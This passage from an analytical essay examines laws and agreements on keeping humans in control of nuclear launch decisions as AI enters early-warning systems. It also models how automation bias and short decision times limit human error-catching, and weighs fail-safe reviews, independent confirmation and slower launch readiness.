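A month later, Congress stated a policy on the subject in Section 1638 of its annual defence law. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This is weaker than a ban, although AI Frontiers lists the section among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. The section contains no penalty, and it welcomes careful use of AI to strengthen early-warning networks.

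Congress was considering a firmer ban in 2026. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. For military AI more generally, it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has been in Pentagon policy for years without a clear definition.

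The ban was not yet law in the autumn. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, records that on 23 July senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill passed by the full House with one that had only cleared the Senate committee.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

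Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's own account called more generally for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

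Bessent's version, unlike the 2024 agreement, covers conventional weapons, but its wording is looser because an officer who passes on a machine's recommendation is "involved" in the decision without controlling it.

| Commitment | Status | Limit on launching | Limit on AI in warning or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of one administration | A human takes part | A human takes part in critical steps |
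| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political agreement | Humans control the decision | None |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statement of policy in law | AI should not weaken the need for human action | General call for care |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Not law by mid-October | AI may not make the decision | General rules on human judgement |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Known from officials' remarks | Humans are involved | None known |

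Other countries have made fewer promises or less specific ones. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but it does not bind governments.

A ban on automated launch would also be very hard to verify. A government could add an automatic launch mode to its software without changing any hardware that inspectors could see, and no country would let a rival read the code.

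### A few minutes to approve

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) doubts that keeping a human in charge is enough. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she argues that it becomes unclear what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments, or must rely on AI just to keep up.

A person needs both time and independence from the machine to catch its errors. Suppose a machine wrongly confirms a false alarm, and a person who looks for the error takes two minutes on average to find it. Under the exponential distribution used earlier, the chance of finding it within w minutes is 1 − e^(−w/2). But the experiments on automation bias suggest that some people will accept the machine's answer without looking. The table shows the share of errors that people would catch.

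| Minutes available | Everyone checks | Half of people check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 20% |
| 2 | 63% | 32% |
| 5 | 92% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

Five minutes is enough to catch most errors if everybody checks, but if only half do, at most 50% of errors are caught even with ten minutes. A rule that a person must approve the launch doesn't change these numbers, because it affects neither the time available nor the person's willingness to check.

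Defenders of the rule can reply that a person might refuse to launch without finding any error. Petrov rejected the 1983 alarm partly because he found such an attack implausible, and about a third of participants in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation declined to launch. If only half of people checked for an error, but a third of those who missed it refused anyway, a person with one minute would still stop about 46% of mistaken launches, while an automatic system would stop none.

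This reply is strong, because a rule that prevented nearly half of such launches would be worth having. People also have a good record when several see the evidence, as when nearly all the Soviet command centres ignored a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s. But those people could consult others or compare the order with what they knew, while a president who sees only the machine's summary has fewer ways to check it.

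The rule helps most when time runs out. If a launch requires a deliberate human order, the missiles stay in their silos when a president is still undecided at the deadline. If people can only veto a machine's decision, the same indecision lets the missiles launch and start a war. That system could still be described as having a human "involved", so the text of any agreement needs to make the difference explicit. Section 1638's phrase "positive human actions" does this, though only as a principle.

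Speed makes an automatic launch especially dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a missile launch is irreversible.

There is therefore a good case for banning automated launch, even though a ban wouldn't give leaders more time to decide. The United States would give up almost nothing, because its submarines can retaliate later on a human order. Russia has more to fear from an attack on its leaders and its silos. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. Moscow might find it easier to accept a ban that allowed a system like Perimeter, in which a human makes the final decision after nuclear explosions, than one that forbade all automation.

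### Measures that address the minutes

Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI, which are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Williams also warns that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI and AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations.

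A review could measure how the available time is used, though it would not add any. Reviewers could time how long a commander has between receiving the software's assessment and having to act. They could also insert false data into exercises without telling the staff, and count how many noticed. If half of the staff accepted the error, as in the right-hand column of the table, the reviewers would know that a longer deadline alone would not help much. The Senate committee's draft includes a related measure, a database of failures and near misses involving military AI and autonomous weapons. The database would be more useful for nuclear safety if it covered warning software as well as weapons.

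The next measure is to confirm an attack without AI, using a separate route from the sensors to the people who decide. Suppose the software wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, and officers who check the raw data separately make the same mistake equally often. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 false alarms. If the officers see only what the software has processed, both could be wrong nearly once in 100. New software should therefore not replace the direct data links that helped officers reject the false warning of June 1980.

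But independent confirmation takes time, and a president under a deadline will be tempted to skip it when it is most valuable.

Better displays would take less time. In the earlier example, a score of 95% could correspond to a real chance of attack below 1% in peacetime. A display could state the uncertainty more clearly, such as "about one alarm like this in 100 would be real". It could also show which sensors had reported nothing, which is easy to overlook on a screen full of missile tracks. But no software can measure how likely an attack was before the alarm, so an accurate display would have to give a range, which might be too wide to help in a crisis.

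Making missiles slower to launch would do more for human control than any of these measures, because it would remove the need to decide before impact. If the safety switches in the silos were open and crews needed half a day to close them, a president could still make the decision that the rule requires, but would have hours to question the warning. Even advisers who trusted the software completely would learn that the warning was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.
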